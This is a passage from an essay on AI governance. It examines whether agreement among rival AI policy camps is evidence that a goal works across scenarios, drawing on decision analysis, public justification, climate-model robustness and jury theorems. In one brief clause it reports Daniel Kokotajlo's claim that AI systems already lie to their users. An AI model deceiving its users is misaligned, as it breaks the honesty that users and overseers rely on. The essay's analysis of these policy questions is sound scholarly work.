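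The split they described persists in research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, found that safety and ethics researchers work largely separately and that the connections between their fields are fragile. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used an AI model to classify papers from both fields and checked a subset by hand. They counted 95.4 per cent of the papers as disengaged from the other field. Only 59 of the 3,555 papers in their collection engaged seriously with the other field and combined its concerns with their own. The percentage probably exaggerates the hostility between the fields, because a narrow technical paper would count as disengaged even if its authors had no quarrel with the other field.

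Researchers in both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics researchers mostly want governance to assign liability and keep developers accountable, while safety researchers want it to make systems technically reliable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call for a vocabulary that separates factual disputes from conflicts of values, so that cooperation does not produce a "false consensus".

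### Whose consent counts

Cross-camp acceptability concerns only the major camps, so it depends a good deal on who decides which camps are major. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a comparison of public consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia, observes that officials tend to rely on academics and business leaders who have developed AI or invested in it. If officials relied on the same people to list the camps, they would probably include the accelerationists but might well omit the people whose jobs or privacy are at stake.

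Political philosophers have proposed giving a say to everyone a decision affects, or to everyone who has to obey it. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, argues that neither principle works in general. A rejected suitor has a great deal at stake in someone else's choice of spouse but has no right to vote on it. She separates who should decide from how they should decide, including whose interests they should consider. In her view, who should decide depends on the purpose and values of the practice concerned.

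A small camp that happens to be right is a hard case for the definition. Suppose the researchers at MIRI are right about superintelligence, and every larger group prefers a disclosure law that would do nothing to prevent the disaster MIRI predicts. If "major" means large or influential, an analyst can leave MIRI out and correctly report that the law has cross-camp acceptability. Giving MIRI a veto would fix this example, but nobody knows in advance which small groups are right, and if every small group had a veto, hardly any law would count as acceptable.

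Philosophers call a general version of this problem the empty set objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* gives Gerald Gaus's reply that most people prefer an imperfect rule to no rule, so they have reason to accept many rules they don't much like. That may not persuade MIRI's researchers, who could think a weak law is worse than none if it makes people complacent. It seems better for acceptability to measure only what people accept. If the small camp's scenario is plausible, analysts should test the law against it separately, however few people believe in it.

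Suppose a frontier developer agrees that incident reports would protect the public but opposes the bill only because the company would have to hire staff to write them. Many theorists of public justification would disregard a refusal based only on selfishness or confusion, because they ask what people would have reason to accept if they reasoned well and had good information. Bargaining theorists such as David Gauthier give self-interest a larger role because they think a justified rule has to advance each party's interests.

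Valentini's distinction suggests that legislators should consider the firm's costs when they design the reporting duty, perhaps by shortening the forms, but should not give the firm a veto. The costs may also matter to people who own no shares in the firm. If only the largest developers could afford to comply, customers could object that they would lose the benefits of competition.

In practice the firm may have enough money to stop the bill anyway. The groups that can block a goal are therefore not necessarily the people to whom its supporters owe a justification. Cross-camp acceptability is closer to a measure of who can block the goal. A bill can remain acceptable across camps when one firm complains, but not if that complaint turns the accelerationist camp against it, however selfish the motive.

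### Why acceptability matters in itself

Agreement among the camps would be worth having even if it were no guide to how a goal would perform. One reason is legitimacy, which *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) defines as a widespread belief among people subject to power that those who hold it exercise it rightfully. Abiri points to social media companies, which gave far more people a way to speak and still faced a revolt over who had the right to set the rules. "Performance doesn't guarantee recognition," he writes, arguing that voluntary compliance and durable policy depend on both. A licensing law that does well in every scenario on paper could still do badly in practice if developers and users refused to cooperate with it.

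Agreement among the camps does not guarantee legitimacy either, because their leaders are mostly professionals and the public may reject what they agree on. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) proposes a scale for rating the legitimacy of AI governance. The top rating requires authorization through a deliberative legislative process, with public reasons that reasonable people of different outlooks could accept. A private deal among the four camps would not meet that standard. But a camp can lose a vote and still regard the law as legitimate. Abiri cites research by Tom Tyler showing that people are more willing to accept decisions that go against them when authorities give intelligible explanations.

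A law that opposing camps accept should also last longer, because whichever camp takes power next has less reason to repeal it, though how long such laws last in practice is an empirical question. The argument is strongest when a camp endorses the law on principle and weakest when it has only failed to object, because it may never have considered the law and could still oppose it.

The argument from respect concerns the people who would have to live under the rule. Laws rest on coercion, and many philosophers think we show respect for people as free and equal by coercing them only for reasons they could accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the principle as follows, where L is a coercive law, P is a public and R_i is a reason that member i has:

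L is justified in P if and only if each member i of P has sufficient reason R_i to endorse L.

Versions of the principle differ on whether people's reasons must be ones that everyone could share. "Convergence" theorists allow each person a different reason, just as two people can trade apples for bananas for different reasons. The more common "consensus" view requires shareable reasons. An incompletely theorized agreement could easily satisfy convergence theorists, but consensus theorists would ask whether each camp could also hold the others' reasons.

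The principle is mainly about coercion, so it requires more agreement for a ban on unlicensed releases than for a grant to study verification. Many of its supporters add a presumption in favour of liberty, which means that whoever wants to interfere must justify doing so. Those who opposed SB 1047 on principle made much the same point.

Safety and ethics advocates can reply that AI companies also impose things on people who never agreed to them. Abiri notes that frontier developers already choose, without any public authorization, the rules their models follow, and that these rules affect what people around the world can say and find out. If the safety camp is right about the danger, developers also expose everyone to a risk that most people had no say in. When the camps cannot agree on a law, people still live with the rules and risks that the companies have chosen.

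## Where the two properties come apart

People who plan under deep uncertainty often treat ignorance and disagreement as a single problem. The standard definition of deep uncertainty makes this easy to do, since versions such as Kwakkel's cover both. *Agreeing on Robust Decisions* (Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues, 2014), a World Bank working paper on climate and infrastructure, uses nearly the same definition and describes a robust decision as one that performs well across "a wide range of futures, preferences, and worldviews".

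This combines two tests. Engineers can find out whether a dam would hold in a very wet century without asking anybody's opinion of dams, but they would have to ask farmers, boaters and conservationists to find out whether they would all tolerate it. Combining the tests makes practical sense, though, because one procedure helps with both.

### Agreeing on decisions instead of assumptions

Analysts usually ask everyone to agree on assumptions first, and then work out which option is best under them. Kalra and colleagues show how this can go wrong, using the example of a roughly $20 billion system to protect New Orleans from the strongest hurricanes. Its benefits range from less than $1 billion to more than $90 billion, depending on the discount rate, how often such storms will strike and how much damage a flood does. Nobody has settled these questions, and people who already know which answer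 they want can press for the assumptions that produce it.

The alternative is to reverse the order, so that analysts first test each option under everybody's assumptions and the parties then look for a decision they can all accept. In one of the paper's examples, a local government has to choose a plan for a forested river catchment and asks four experts what to prepare for. The first expects the future to resemble the past. The second expects more rain and more demand for timber, the third less rain and more demand for timber, and the fourth less rain and pressure to plant trees. Plan 1 is the best choice if the future resembles the past. But in the wetter future it scores −2 and Plan 2 scores 3, so Plan 1's regret there is 5. Plans 2 and 3 never have a regret above 1.

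The experts can accept Plan 3 without settling their argument about rain, because any of them who gives up a favourite plan for it loses at most one point in the future they expect. This is one reason the two properties often go together. If a plan has low regret in every scenario, anyone who is sure of a particular scenario gives up little by accepting it.

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency in Southern California used Robust Decision Making in this way. Its water plan led to unacceptable costs in 120 of 200 futures. The agency made the plan more flexible and added recycling and storage, which cut the number to 25. According to Kalra and colleagues, the analysis also helped the agency build consensus among its customers, even those dubious about climate change.

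A board of American and Canadian members reviewed the rules for releasing water from Lake Superior. It asked boating, shipping, hydroelectric and environmental groups, among others, which lake levels they would find unacceptable. Two sets of rules did best by these standards over a very wide range of climates, but even they failed in some quite plausible ones. The board therefore recommended a programme for monitoring and revising whichever rules it adopted. The board could not have found this problem by asking the groups which rules they preferred, because it appeared only when analysts tested the rules against the climates.

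### Three worldviews and one lake

Lempert and Turner (2020), in *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, built the disagreement into their model. They imagined a town on the shore of a clean lake, where a proposed development would bring jobs and pollution. Too much pollution would push the lake past a tipping point, but nobody knows where that point is. The model uses three worldviews from the cultural theory of risk, which describes how people's social commitments shape their fears. Roughly, individualists think nature recovers from most things, egalitarians think it is fragile, and hierarchists think experts can manage it within limits.

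Each worldview has its own facts about the lake and its own objectives for the town. Lempert (2021), in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, sets out the steps. A strategy is a rule for adjusting policy as conditions change, and it has four settings:

- the target level of pollution
- how sharply to regulate when pollution exceeds the target
- how strongly to respond to warnings
- how much job training to provide at a given rate of unemployment

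For each worldview, an algorithm searches for strategies that cannot do better on one objective without doing worse on another. *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem* had demonstrated this kind of search on an earlier lake problem. Lempert and Turner then judged each worldview's strategies from the standpoint of the others. They measured regret as the distance between a strategy's results and the nearest of the best results available under the other worldview.

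Lempert and Turner display the comparisons in a "utopia–dystopia matrix", with a row for each strategy and a column for each worldview that might turn out to be correct. The original type of rule wasn't acceptable enough to egalitarians, so the revised version also allows regulation to stay constant until development becomes clean enough. Lempert and Turner could then look for compromises that performed well under several worldviews.

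In her commentary *On Decision-Analytical Support for Wicked Policy Issues*, Linnerooth-Bayer (2021) welcomed the separate analyses. In her experience, people who change their minds during a consultation usually change them back when they return to their allies. She had worked on a three-year process in an Italian town threatened by landslides, where researchers sorted 43 interviews into three accounts of the problem: overdevelopment of the mountain, heavier rain and a shortage of money. The group behind each account designed its own plan with technical experts, and the groups then negotiated a compromise without agreeing on the cause. She thought the matrix could have helped with that negotiation, but wondered whether sophisticated tools might exclude some of the people they were meant to help. Stern (2021), in *On Modeling Worldviews in Quantitative Decision Support*, would prefer to ask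 people about their concerns first and build the model around those. He also warned that the added complexity could reduce accessibility and trust.

Relying on the particular compromises would be unwise. *Value personas based quantitative decision support* (Schönwandt, Kahlen and Lichte, 2023) re-ran the study and got markedly different strategies, including only one for egalitarians, where Lempert and Turner had found a range. This doesn't refute the original, because the re-run used different software and stopped the search after 10,000 iterations, although its trials suggested the search needed about 80,000 to settle.

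Schönwandt and colleagues also replaced the worldviews with 49 combinations of values, and used a formula to derive the lake's properties from each one. The critical level of pollution, where the lake tips, is 0.2 for an imaginary person who cares about nature and conformity, and 0.9 for one who values change and disregards nature. A real lake's tipping point doesn't depend on the values of the people who live beside it.

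Lempert and Turner's matrix has a milder version of this problem. Each column changes both the facts and the standards for judging the result, so a bad score could mean that the lake dies or only that people with that worldview dislike the strategy. To tell these apart, an analyst would need nine columns, one for each pairing of three sets of facts with three sets of values.

### The coverage argument

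In the forest and lake examples, the scenarios came from the people whose agreement the analysts wanted. If AI policy worked the same way, agreement among the camps would be a convenient shortcut to scenario robustness. The argument for taking this shortcut has four premises:

1. Coverage: every relevant scenario is the main expectation of at least one camp.
2. Sound judgement: each camp correctly judges how a goal would perform in the scenario it expects.
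3. Shared values: the camps agree on what counts as a good result.
4. Sincerity: a camp accepts a goal only if it thinks the goal would help.

If a goal would fail in some scenario, the camp that expects that scenario should notice and object. So a goal that every camp accepts should work in every scenario. In this argument, each camp checks the goal against the scenario it expects and can veto it. A separate question is whether the camps' agreement is also evidence that the goal is sound, as agreement among several doctors might be evidence for a diagnosis.

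Forecasts about AI differ widely. The magazine Prospect, for example, contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI as a normal technology with the warnings of Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who says that AI systems already lie to their users. This range makes coverage plausible but doesn't guarantee it, because there can be gaps between forecasts. *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* describes a company board choosing between an old product and a new one. Members disagreed about several probabilities and financial values, but the old product came out ahead only if three figures changed together, and no member believed all three changes. The board therefore approved the new product. This was a sensible way to decide, but the board's agreement didn't protect the company if all three changes turned out to be right.

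AI policy would have a similar gap if hawks studied rivalry with China, safety advocates studied loss of control, and nobody studied the two together, though *AI 2027* does combine them. None of the four camps mainly expects a government or company to seize power, yet that scenario changed the choice under minimax regret in the earlier example. People who expect AI to amount to very little may also be missing from the debate, since they have little reason to join it. *Anticipating Surprises by Expanding a Risk Assessment's Possibility Space Into the Unknown* suggests searching more systematically for unfamiliar possibilities when stakeholders frame the analysis.

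A camp that expects a scenario has a reason to study it, but can still misjudge what a policy would do in it, as the AI Futures Project did with its first draft of a pause agreement. The safety groups that split over a federal draft in June 2026 may also have disagreed about its effects, in which case some of them were wrong about a scenario they all took seriously.

The premise of shared values is more important than it looks, because people with different values and different beliefs can agree by accident. Suppose a bill allows welfare offices to decide claims with AI, subject to audits. An accelerationist expects the auditors to approve nearly every system, and an ethics advocate expects them to block nearly every system. Each is 80 per cent sure. Each scores the result they want as 3 and the opposite result as −5. The expected payoff is the same for both:

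0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−5) = 1.4

Both support the bill because both expect to win, and at least one of them is wrong. If we average their scores, the bill is worth −1 whatever the auditors do.

Economists and philosophers call this spurious unanimity. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes it as two disagreements that cancel out and leave a superficial consensus. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2016) uses it to criticise the principle that society should follow any preference all its members share, objecting that the principle ignores whether they also share their reasons. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* argues more narrowly that society need not endorse a unanimous choice based on contradictory beliefs. The narrower objection seems better for AI policy, because having different reasons can be harmless. Sunstein's judges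 disagree about why free speech matters, but they can all expect the same consequences from ruling for the marchers.

Agreement is often insincere, too. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) notes that some factions in the AI debate want revenue and others are concerned with national security. Neither the accelerationists' bargain nor the hawks' silence on the imaginary incident bill is evidence that the reporting duty would work in the future that camp expects.

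### Camps that are not certain

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. Members of a camp can think one scenario is the most likely without being certain of it, so they may accept a policy that does badly in that scenario because it would do well in the others.

The table below uses the payoffs from the earlier worked example and invented probabilities for each camp. The last three columns give each policy's expected payoff, which is the sum of its payoffs weighted by the probability the camp gives each scenario. Every camp uses the same payoffs and accepts a policy if its expected payoff is at least zero.

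| Camp | Slow progress | Hard alignment | Hostile rivalry | Transparency law | Verification and security | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationists | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.85 | −0.4 | −3.25 |
| Ethics advocates | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.2 | −2.5 |
| Hawks | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Safety advocates | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

The accelerationists fit the table only roughly. Many of them expect fast progress with AI that is easy to control, and the table has no such scenario. The closest is slow progress, because in both futures strict rules would mostly cost money and prevent little harm. Analysts and camps can each leave out scenarios that matter to the other.

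All four camps accept the transparency law. The package of verification research and secure data centres has the smallest maximum regret of the original policies, but accelerationists reject it because they think the money will probably be wasted. That is reasonable given their beliefs, and they would accept the package if they put the chance of slow progress below five in six. Hawks and safety advocates would each gain much more from the package than from the transparency law. Requiring every camp's consent would block the package because one camp is confident that progress will be slow.

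Agreement can also let through a policy that does serious harm. Let q be the probability a camp gives to its main scenario, x the policy's payoff there, and M the most the policy could score in any other scenario. The camp's expected payoff can be no higher than qx + (1 − q)M. If the camp accepts the policy, this has to be at least zero, which gives a lower limit on x:

x ≥ −(1 − q)M ÷ q

For safety advocates, q is 0.6. If M is 6, the limit is −(0.4 × 6) ÷ 0.6 = −4. Their acceptance therefore guarantees only that the policy will score no worse than −4 if alignment is hard, the same score licensing gets when progress is slow.

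Suppose the government proposes a large data-centre construction programme. It scores 6 under slow progress or hostile rivalry, but −3 if alignment is hard, because it speeds up AI that nobody can control. The expected payoff is 5.55 for accelerationists, 5.1 for ethics advocates and hawks, and 0.6 for safety advocates. All four camps accept the programme, even though it would do harm if alignment is hard, the future that safety advocates consider most likely. Licensing would score 6 in that future, so the programme's maximum regret is 9.

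The limit depends heavily on how sure the camp is of its scenario. With M still at 6, a camp that is 90 per cent sure will reject anything that scores below about −0.67 there. A camp that is 50 per cent sure might accept a score of −6. People who admit they could be wrong are usually better forecasters, but their approval of a policy gives less protection against a bad result in the scenario they expect. The limit reaches zero only when the camp is certain (q = 1), and the coverage argument then works. Lempert and Turner's matrix comes close to this case, because one worldview is taken to be correct in each column.

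The lowest score a camp will accept in the scenario it expects also depends on how much the policy could gain in the others. For safety advocates considering a modest policy that could score at most 2 in the other scenarios, that limit is about −1.33. Agreement is therefore more reassuring about a modest disclosure duty than about an ambitious programme, whose larger possible gains can win support from people who doubt their own forecast.

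Bargains and mistakes make the limit worse. If safety advocates received an unrelated concession worth 1.2 points to them in every scenario, they could accept a policy that scored −6 under hard alignment. They could also accept it without a concession if they overestimated its score in that scenario by two points.

One way to repair the argument is to use a stricter test for agreement. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* proposes counting unanimity only under beliefs that society can consider reasonable. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, similarly limit the unanimity principle to preferences that hold when people's beliefs are imprecise. In the spirit of these proposals, we could ask each camp whether it would still accept a policy if it had another camp's factual beliefs.

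The welfare bill fails this test because an accelerationist who shared the ethics advocate's forecast would expect a payoff of −3.4 and withdraw support. But the data-centre programme passes, because its expected payoff is positive under the beliefs of all four camps. It is negative only for someone who thinks the chance of hard alignment is more than two in three. Many of MIRI's researchers probably do, so the result depends on whether the analyst counts their beliefs as reasonable.

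An analyst could avoid that choice by allowing every possible belief, including certainty about any one scenario. If the camps share values, a policy would then pass only if it did no harm in any scenario, which is one of the standards for scenario robustness. But the analyst would then have to know how the policy performs in each scenario, and would no longer need to ask what the camps believe.

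### Goals with both, one or neither

A real goal can have either property without the other. In the table below, a goal has scenario robustness if it serves its purpose in every scenario where that purpose matters and does little harm in the rest. The scenarios are the same three as before, and the placements are judgements.

| | Scenario robustness | No scenario robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-camp acceptability | Government testing of models for dangerous abilities | Retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI |
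| No cross-camp acceptability | Verification research and secure data centres | Shutting down frontier development |

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models. Tests can reveal opportunities for misuse if progress is slow, give some warning if AI becomes hard to control, and help officials judge a rival's progress. Safety advocates and hawks both want this information, and even a16z has suggested federal testing for dangerous abilities. Ethics advocates might object if testing drew attention away from present harms, so their acceptance probably depends on what else CAISI does. Testing might well lose its place in the left-hand column if policies were judged by minimax regret, because information alone could fall far short of the best policy if alignment is hard.

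Few people oppose retraining, but it fails in the AI Futures Project's scenario where AI can also do the new jobs, which is when the most people would need help.

Verification research and secure data centres have low regret in the worked example, but accelerationists object to the cost. They could also see research into verifying a pause as preparation for the slowdown they want to prevent. Other goals in this cell may lack support but face less direct opposition.

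Yudkowsky's proposal to shut down frontier development would give up large benefits if the danger turned out to be small, and could let a rival that kept going take the lead. Most camps oppose it, as do some safety advocates. It might still be the best policy if alignment is hard enough and other countries stop too.

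## When agreement is evidence and when it is not

The coverage argument failed to show that a goal every camp accepts must do well in every scenario. Agreement could still be evidence that it will, just as a positive medical test is evidence of a disease without proving it. Such a test is informative if people with the disease test positive more often than people without it. Similarly, the value of agreement as evidence depends on how likely the camps would have been to agree on an AI policy goal if it lacked scenario robustness.

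### The likelihood-ratio test

Let R mean that a goal has scenario robustness and A that every camp accepts it. P(A | R) is the probability that the camps accept a goal that has scenario robustness, and P(A | not R) is the probability that they accept one that lacks it. The first divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. It tells an analyst how far to revise the odds of R, which are the chance that R is true divided by the chance that it is false:

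odds of R after agreement = odds of R before agreement × P(A | R) ÷ P(A | not R)

Agreement among camps is evidence that a goal will work across scenarios if the camps are more likely to agree on goals that do than on goals that don't. If they are equally likely to agree on either kind, their agreement is not evidence either way. If the goals that would work best are the ones that threaten somebody, the camps may accept ineffective goals more readily, and their agreement would be a reason for doubt.

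Suppose an analyst gives each of 200 goals a 30 per cent chance of having scenario robustness before looking at what the camps think. About 60 should then have it and 140 should lack it. If the camps accept half of the 60 and 30 per cent of the 140, they accept 30 goals that have scenario robustness and 42 that don't. An accepted goal therefore has a 30 in 72 chance of having it, or about 42 per cent, up from 30 per cent.

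Now suppose the analyst keeps only the goals that are specific and would require every camp to give something up. The camps can't have endorsed these goals for being vague or demanding nothing, and they rarely accept a goal like this unless they think it would work. The analyst therefore lowers the second probability from 0.3 to 0.05. If everything else stays the same, the camps accept 30 goals with scenario robustness for every 7 without it, and the analyst's belief rises to about 0.81, even though the endorsements are the same as before.

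"If everything else stays the same" is a large assumption, because camps also find it harder to accept a costly goal that would work. If the first probability fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the belief would rise only to 0.63. If both probabilities fell in the same proportion, checking the cost and the wording would not change the belief.

Nobody knows these probabilities for real goals, but we can still use the test in reverse to work out what ratio a given conclusion requires. To raise a belief from 0.3 to more than a half, agreement has to be at least 2.3 times as likely for goals with scenario robustness as for the others. To raise it to 0.9, agreement has to be 21 times as likely. Anyone who cites a joint statement as strong evidence should be willing to defend a ratio of about that size.

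### What it means when climate models agree

Philosophers of science have long argued about a similar problem in climate modeling. Research groups build climate models, run them on the same question and often get the same answer. In *What does it mean when climate models agree*, Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton surveyed six leading climate journals and found 118 articles since 1990 that drew confidence from agreement between models. But the models have a good deal in common, and Pirtle and colleagues argue that agreement without independence confirms nothing, just as it is no surprise when two very similar microscopes show the same thing on the same slide.

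Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, examined several arguments for drawing conclusions about the future climate from agreement among models. She called her findings "disappointing". When the models of the time agreed on an interesting prediction, none of the arguments showed that the prediction was likely to be true, that scientists should be much more confident of it, or that their evidence for it was more secure.

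Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, replies that agreement needs very little independence to count as evidence. Suppose ten models all indicate that a hypothesis is true. Each is a poor guide, only 1.5 times as likely to indicate this if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. If the models were independent, the combined ratio would be 1.5 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 58. But suppose they are so interrelated that the falsehood of the hypothesis is five times as good an explanation of why their answers cluster together. The ratio is then:

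0.2 × 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 12

Someone who started out 50 per cent confident should now be more than 90 per cent confident, even though the models are weak and interrelated.

None of these works discusses AI policy, so applying them to political camps is an extrapolation. There are only four camps, so with the same weak sources and the same penalty for being interrelated, the ratio falls to 0.2 × 1.5⁴, or about 1.01. Agreement among the four would then be almost worthless as evidence. Dividing the camps into ten factions would not restore the higher figure, because factions of one camp have even more in common.

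Dethier also relies on the fact that scientists test climate models against the past climate. They would probably have noticed if the models were more likely to agree on falsehoods than on truths, and when the models are wrong, they tend to be wrong in different ways. Nobody has a comparable record of how often AI camps have been right about policies. Unlike a climate model, a camp may also benefit from the answer it gives.

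Another of Dethier's points applies more easily to AI policy. Agreement can help to decide between a claim and its denial, but not between claims that overlap. If every climate model's estimate of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide falls between 1.5 and 4.5°C, then every estimate also falls between 1 and 5°C. The models agree on both ranges, so their agreement is no reason to prefer the narrower one. Similarly, camps that accept an incident-reporting law may all think it better than no law, but that would be true whether the law prevented one serious accident in a hundred or half of them. To find out how much good the law would do, an analyst should ask each camp for an estimate and look at how widely the estimates are spread.

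Climate scientists add to the confusion by calling a result "robust" when models agree on it. Parker (2024), in *Climate Science*, explains that the latest full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) called a change at a given location robust if at least 80 per cent of the models agreed on its direction. The IPCC does not claim that such results are more likely to be true, though readers often assume they are.

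### Condorcet's theorem and judges who are not independent

Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem gives the classic reason for trusting a majority. It concerns voters answering a yes-or-no question, each with the same probability r of being right. If r is above 0.5 and the voters make their mistakes independently, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. With r at 0.6, a majority of three is right about 65 per cent of the time, a majority of five 68 per cent, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent.

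If r is below 0.5, a larger jury is more likely to be wrong. Parker notes that this can happen to climate models when the true answer is close to the line between yes and no, because a small error that many models share can push them all to the wrong side. Similarly, all the camps could accept a disclosure law that does slightly more harm than good if they all slightly overestimate how many people would read the reports.

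Unanimity among four independent judges with r at 0.6 has a likelihood ratio of (0.6 ÷ 0.4)⁴, or about 5.1, which would raise a belief from 0.3 to 0.68. Judges who get their opinions from the same place are much less informative. Suppose there is some chance that all four simply repeat one source, which is itself right 60 per cent of the time, and that otherwise they judge independently. The effect on the ratio is large:

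| Chance that all four repeat one source | Likelihood ratio if all four say yes | Belief, starting from 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1 | 0.68 |
| 10 per cent | 2.8 | 0.55 |
| 50 per cent | 1.7 | 0.42 |
| 100 per cent | 1.5 | 0.39 |

A 10 per cent chance of copying almost halves the ratio, and adding more judges can lower it further. If twenty judges all say yes and there was a 10 per cent chance that they were copying, the ratio falls to 1.5, the same as for a single judge. Twenty independent judges of this quality would almost never be unanimous, so their unanimity is mainly evidence that they were copying. The same reasoning applies to a long list of organisations that have signed the same letter.

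Researchers have tried to measure this kind of dependence among climate models and, according to Parker, found that a few dozen models may be equivalent to only about a dozen independent ones. If the camps in AI policy were similarly dependent, they would amount to perhaps one or two independent camps.

Parker also suggests using the pattern of votes to learn how reliable the voters are. Suppose they are about equally reliable and fairly independent. If they are repeatedly almost unanimous on questions of the same type, they are probably either very reliable or very unreliable, and background knowledge may rule out the second. If they usually split, their reliability is probably middling. The AI camps split on most questions about advanced AI, so either a typical camp is a mediocre judge of these questions or some camps are much better judges than others, in which case the camps shouldn't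 have equal votes.

Climate scientists have begun to give some models more weight than others. In a recent round of modelling, many models projected more warming than scientists found plausible, although they had done well on general tests. Some researchers then checked how well each model reproduced the warming from 1981 to 2017, when greenhouse gases were rising, and gave less weight to the models that did badly. An analyst could likewise weight each camp more by its record on the question at hand than by its general reputation for good judgement. Hawks might get more weight on chip smuggling, for example, and ethics advocates more weight on how welfare offices use automated decisions.

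### Eliminating rival explanations

Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, thinks independence is the wrong thing to look for. His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. He suspected that only that plant's unusually large grains moved this way, so he tried pollen from other plants and saw the same motion. He then tested whether something alive in the pollen caused it by trying powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and they moved too. By the early twentieth century, physicists had eliminated enough alternatives to conclude that unseen molecules in the liquid were pushing the particles.

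Brown used much the same apparatus and method each time, so his experiments were not very independent. They mattered as evidence because each differed from the last in the one respect that would expose a rival explanation. If the motion came from living matter, for example, the powdered stone should have stayed still. On Schupbach's account, each successful test supports the favoured explanation because a rival has failed. The amount of support depends on how plausible the rival was and how well it had fitted the earlier evidence.

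The likelihood-ratio example works in the same way. Suppose the 0.3 probability that camps accept a goal without scenario robustness consists of 0.15 from vague wording, 0.1 from negligible cost and 0.05 from everything else. If P(A | R) stays at 0.5, ruling out these causes has the following effects:

| Explanation ruled out | Remaining P(A \| not R) | Belief after agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.42 |
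| Negligible cost | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| Vague wording | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Both | 0.05 | 0.81 |

An analyst with time for only one check should therefore test the most likely rival first. Reducing the last 0.05 to zero would be rash. *The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning* (2026) points out that historically influential arguments of this kind have failed because of alternatives their proponents could not have foreseen.

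*Robustness Reexamined* (Harris 2025) argues that Schupbach's account does not work for models with incompatible assumptions, such as climate models that represent cloud formation in rival ways. This matters for AI because the camps' forecasts are also incompatible. Harris thinks agreement can be evidence in such cases, but not because anyone has explained the agreement.

She asks the reader to imagine a detective questioning several people in Room A, exactly one of whom saw a murder. The others can only guess or lie. Each time another person names the same suspect, the detective should become more confident, because the witness is more likely to be among those who have spoken. In Room B, either everyone saw the murder or nobody did, and they have all committed to giving the same answer. After hearing the first person, the detective learns nothing by asking the rest.

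How strongly agreement in Room A counts as evidence depends on how likely the witness is to be there. Suppose, for illustration, that there are two equally likely suspects and four people in the room. The witness tells the truth, and the other three each choose a suspect by tossing a coin. The probability that the first suspect is guilty rises to 62.5 per cent when one person names him, 75 per cent after two, 87.5 per cent after three and 100 per cent after four. But if there is a 50 per cent chance that the witness is absent and all four people are tossing coins, four matching answers raise it only to 75 per cent.

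The AI camps are like the people in Room A if they expect different futures and one of them is right, and like the people in Room B if a goal is worded so that everyone can agree to it whatever they expect. Even in the first case, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement in Room A, because a camp that is right about the most likely future can still accept a goal that would do badly in that future for the sake of gains in other futures.

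### Why AI camps might agree anyway

At least five explanations compete with the idea that the camps accept a goal because it would perform well:

| Rival explanation | How it produces agreement | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | Each camp reads its own policy into the text | Ask each camp separately what the goal would require in a particular case |
| Negligible cost | Nobody loses enough to object | Add a budget, a deadline or a penalty, and ask again |
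| Private interest | Camps gain something that doesn't depend on the goal working | Take away the side benefit, or ask members who don't receive it |
| Shared sources | Camps repeat the same report, expert or funder | Trace each camp's reasons back to their origin |
| Selection of topics | Organisers raise only what everyone already accepted | Count the goals that the organisers considered and dropped |

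Several of these can be true at once, and none shows that a goal is bad. A model-facts label might cost almost nothing and still do some good in every scenario. If low cost fully explains the agreement, the ratio is 1 and the analyst's belief returns to 0.3, where it was before anyone asked the camps. The analyst then has to examine how the label would perform.

Private interest is often the hardest to check, because people don't always know why they support something. Support is more convincing when it goes against a camp's interests, as when a developer backs an audit it expects to fail. But even that support can be self-interested, since a rule that costs a company money may cost its competitors more. Accelerationists suspect Anthropic of backing rules for this reason.

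Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely engage with each other's work. This is bad for cooperation, but it makes agreement between them better evidence, because neither side is likely to have copied the other. If both sides accepted incident reporting after reading the same think-tank paper, their agreement would add little evidence beyond the paper itself.

Yet agreement can still be evidence when the sources have something in common. Lloyd (2015), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, defends this kind of evidence for climate models that share a "causal core", the process by which greenhouse gases warm the planet. Scientists have separate evidence for that process and for many of the models' other assumptions, and the models also reproduce twentieth-century warming. In Lloyd's view, all of this supports the shared explanation, and through it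 the results the models agree on. Camps might similarly accept incident reporting because they all think that officials who learn of one failure can prevent the next. Evidence from other industries that reporting works this way would strengthen the case, but most of the support would come from that evidence, not from the number of camps.

The way topics are selected can make agreement less informative in two ways. Parker observes that climate models tend to agree strongly on questions that scientists could already answer with confidence. Such agreement is probably correct but adds little to what they knew. In politics, organisers may also choose topics because they expect no argument, and a goal can be uncontroversial for reasons unrelated to its quality. If a joint statement lists five agreed goals, the agreement is weaker evidence that the goals are good when the organisers began with sixty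 and dropped every one that would have cost somebody money than when they began with six.

### What an objection shows

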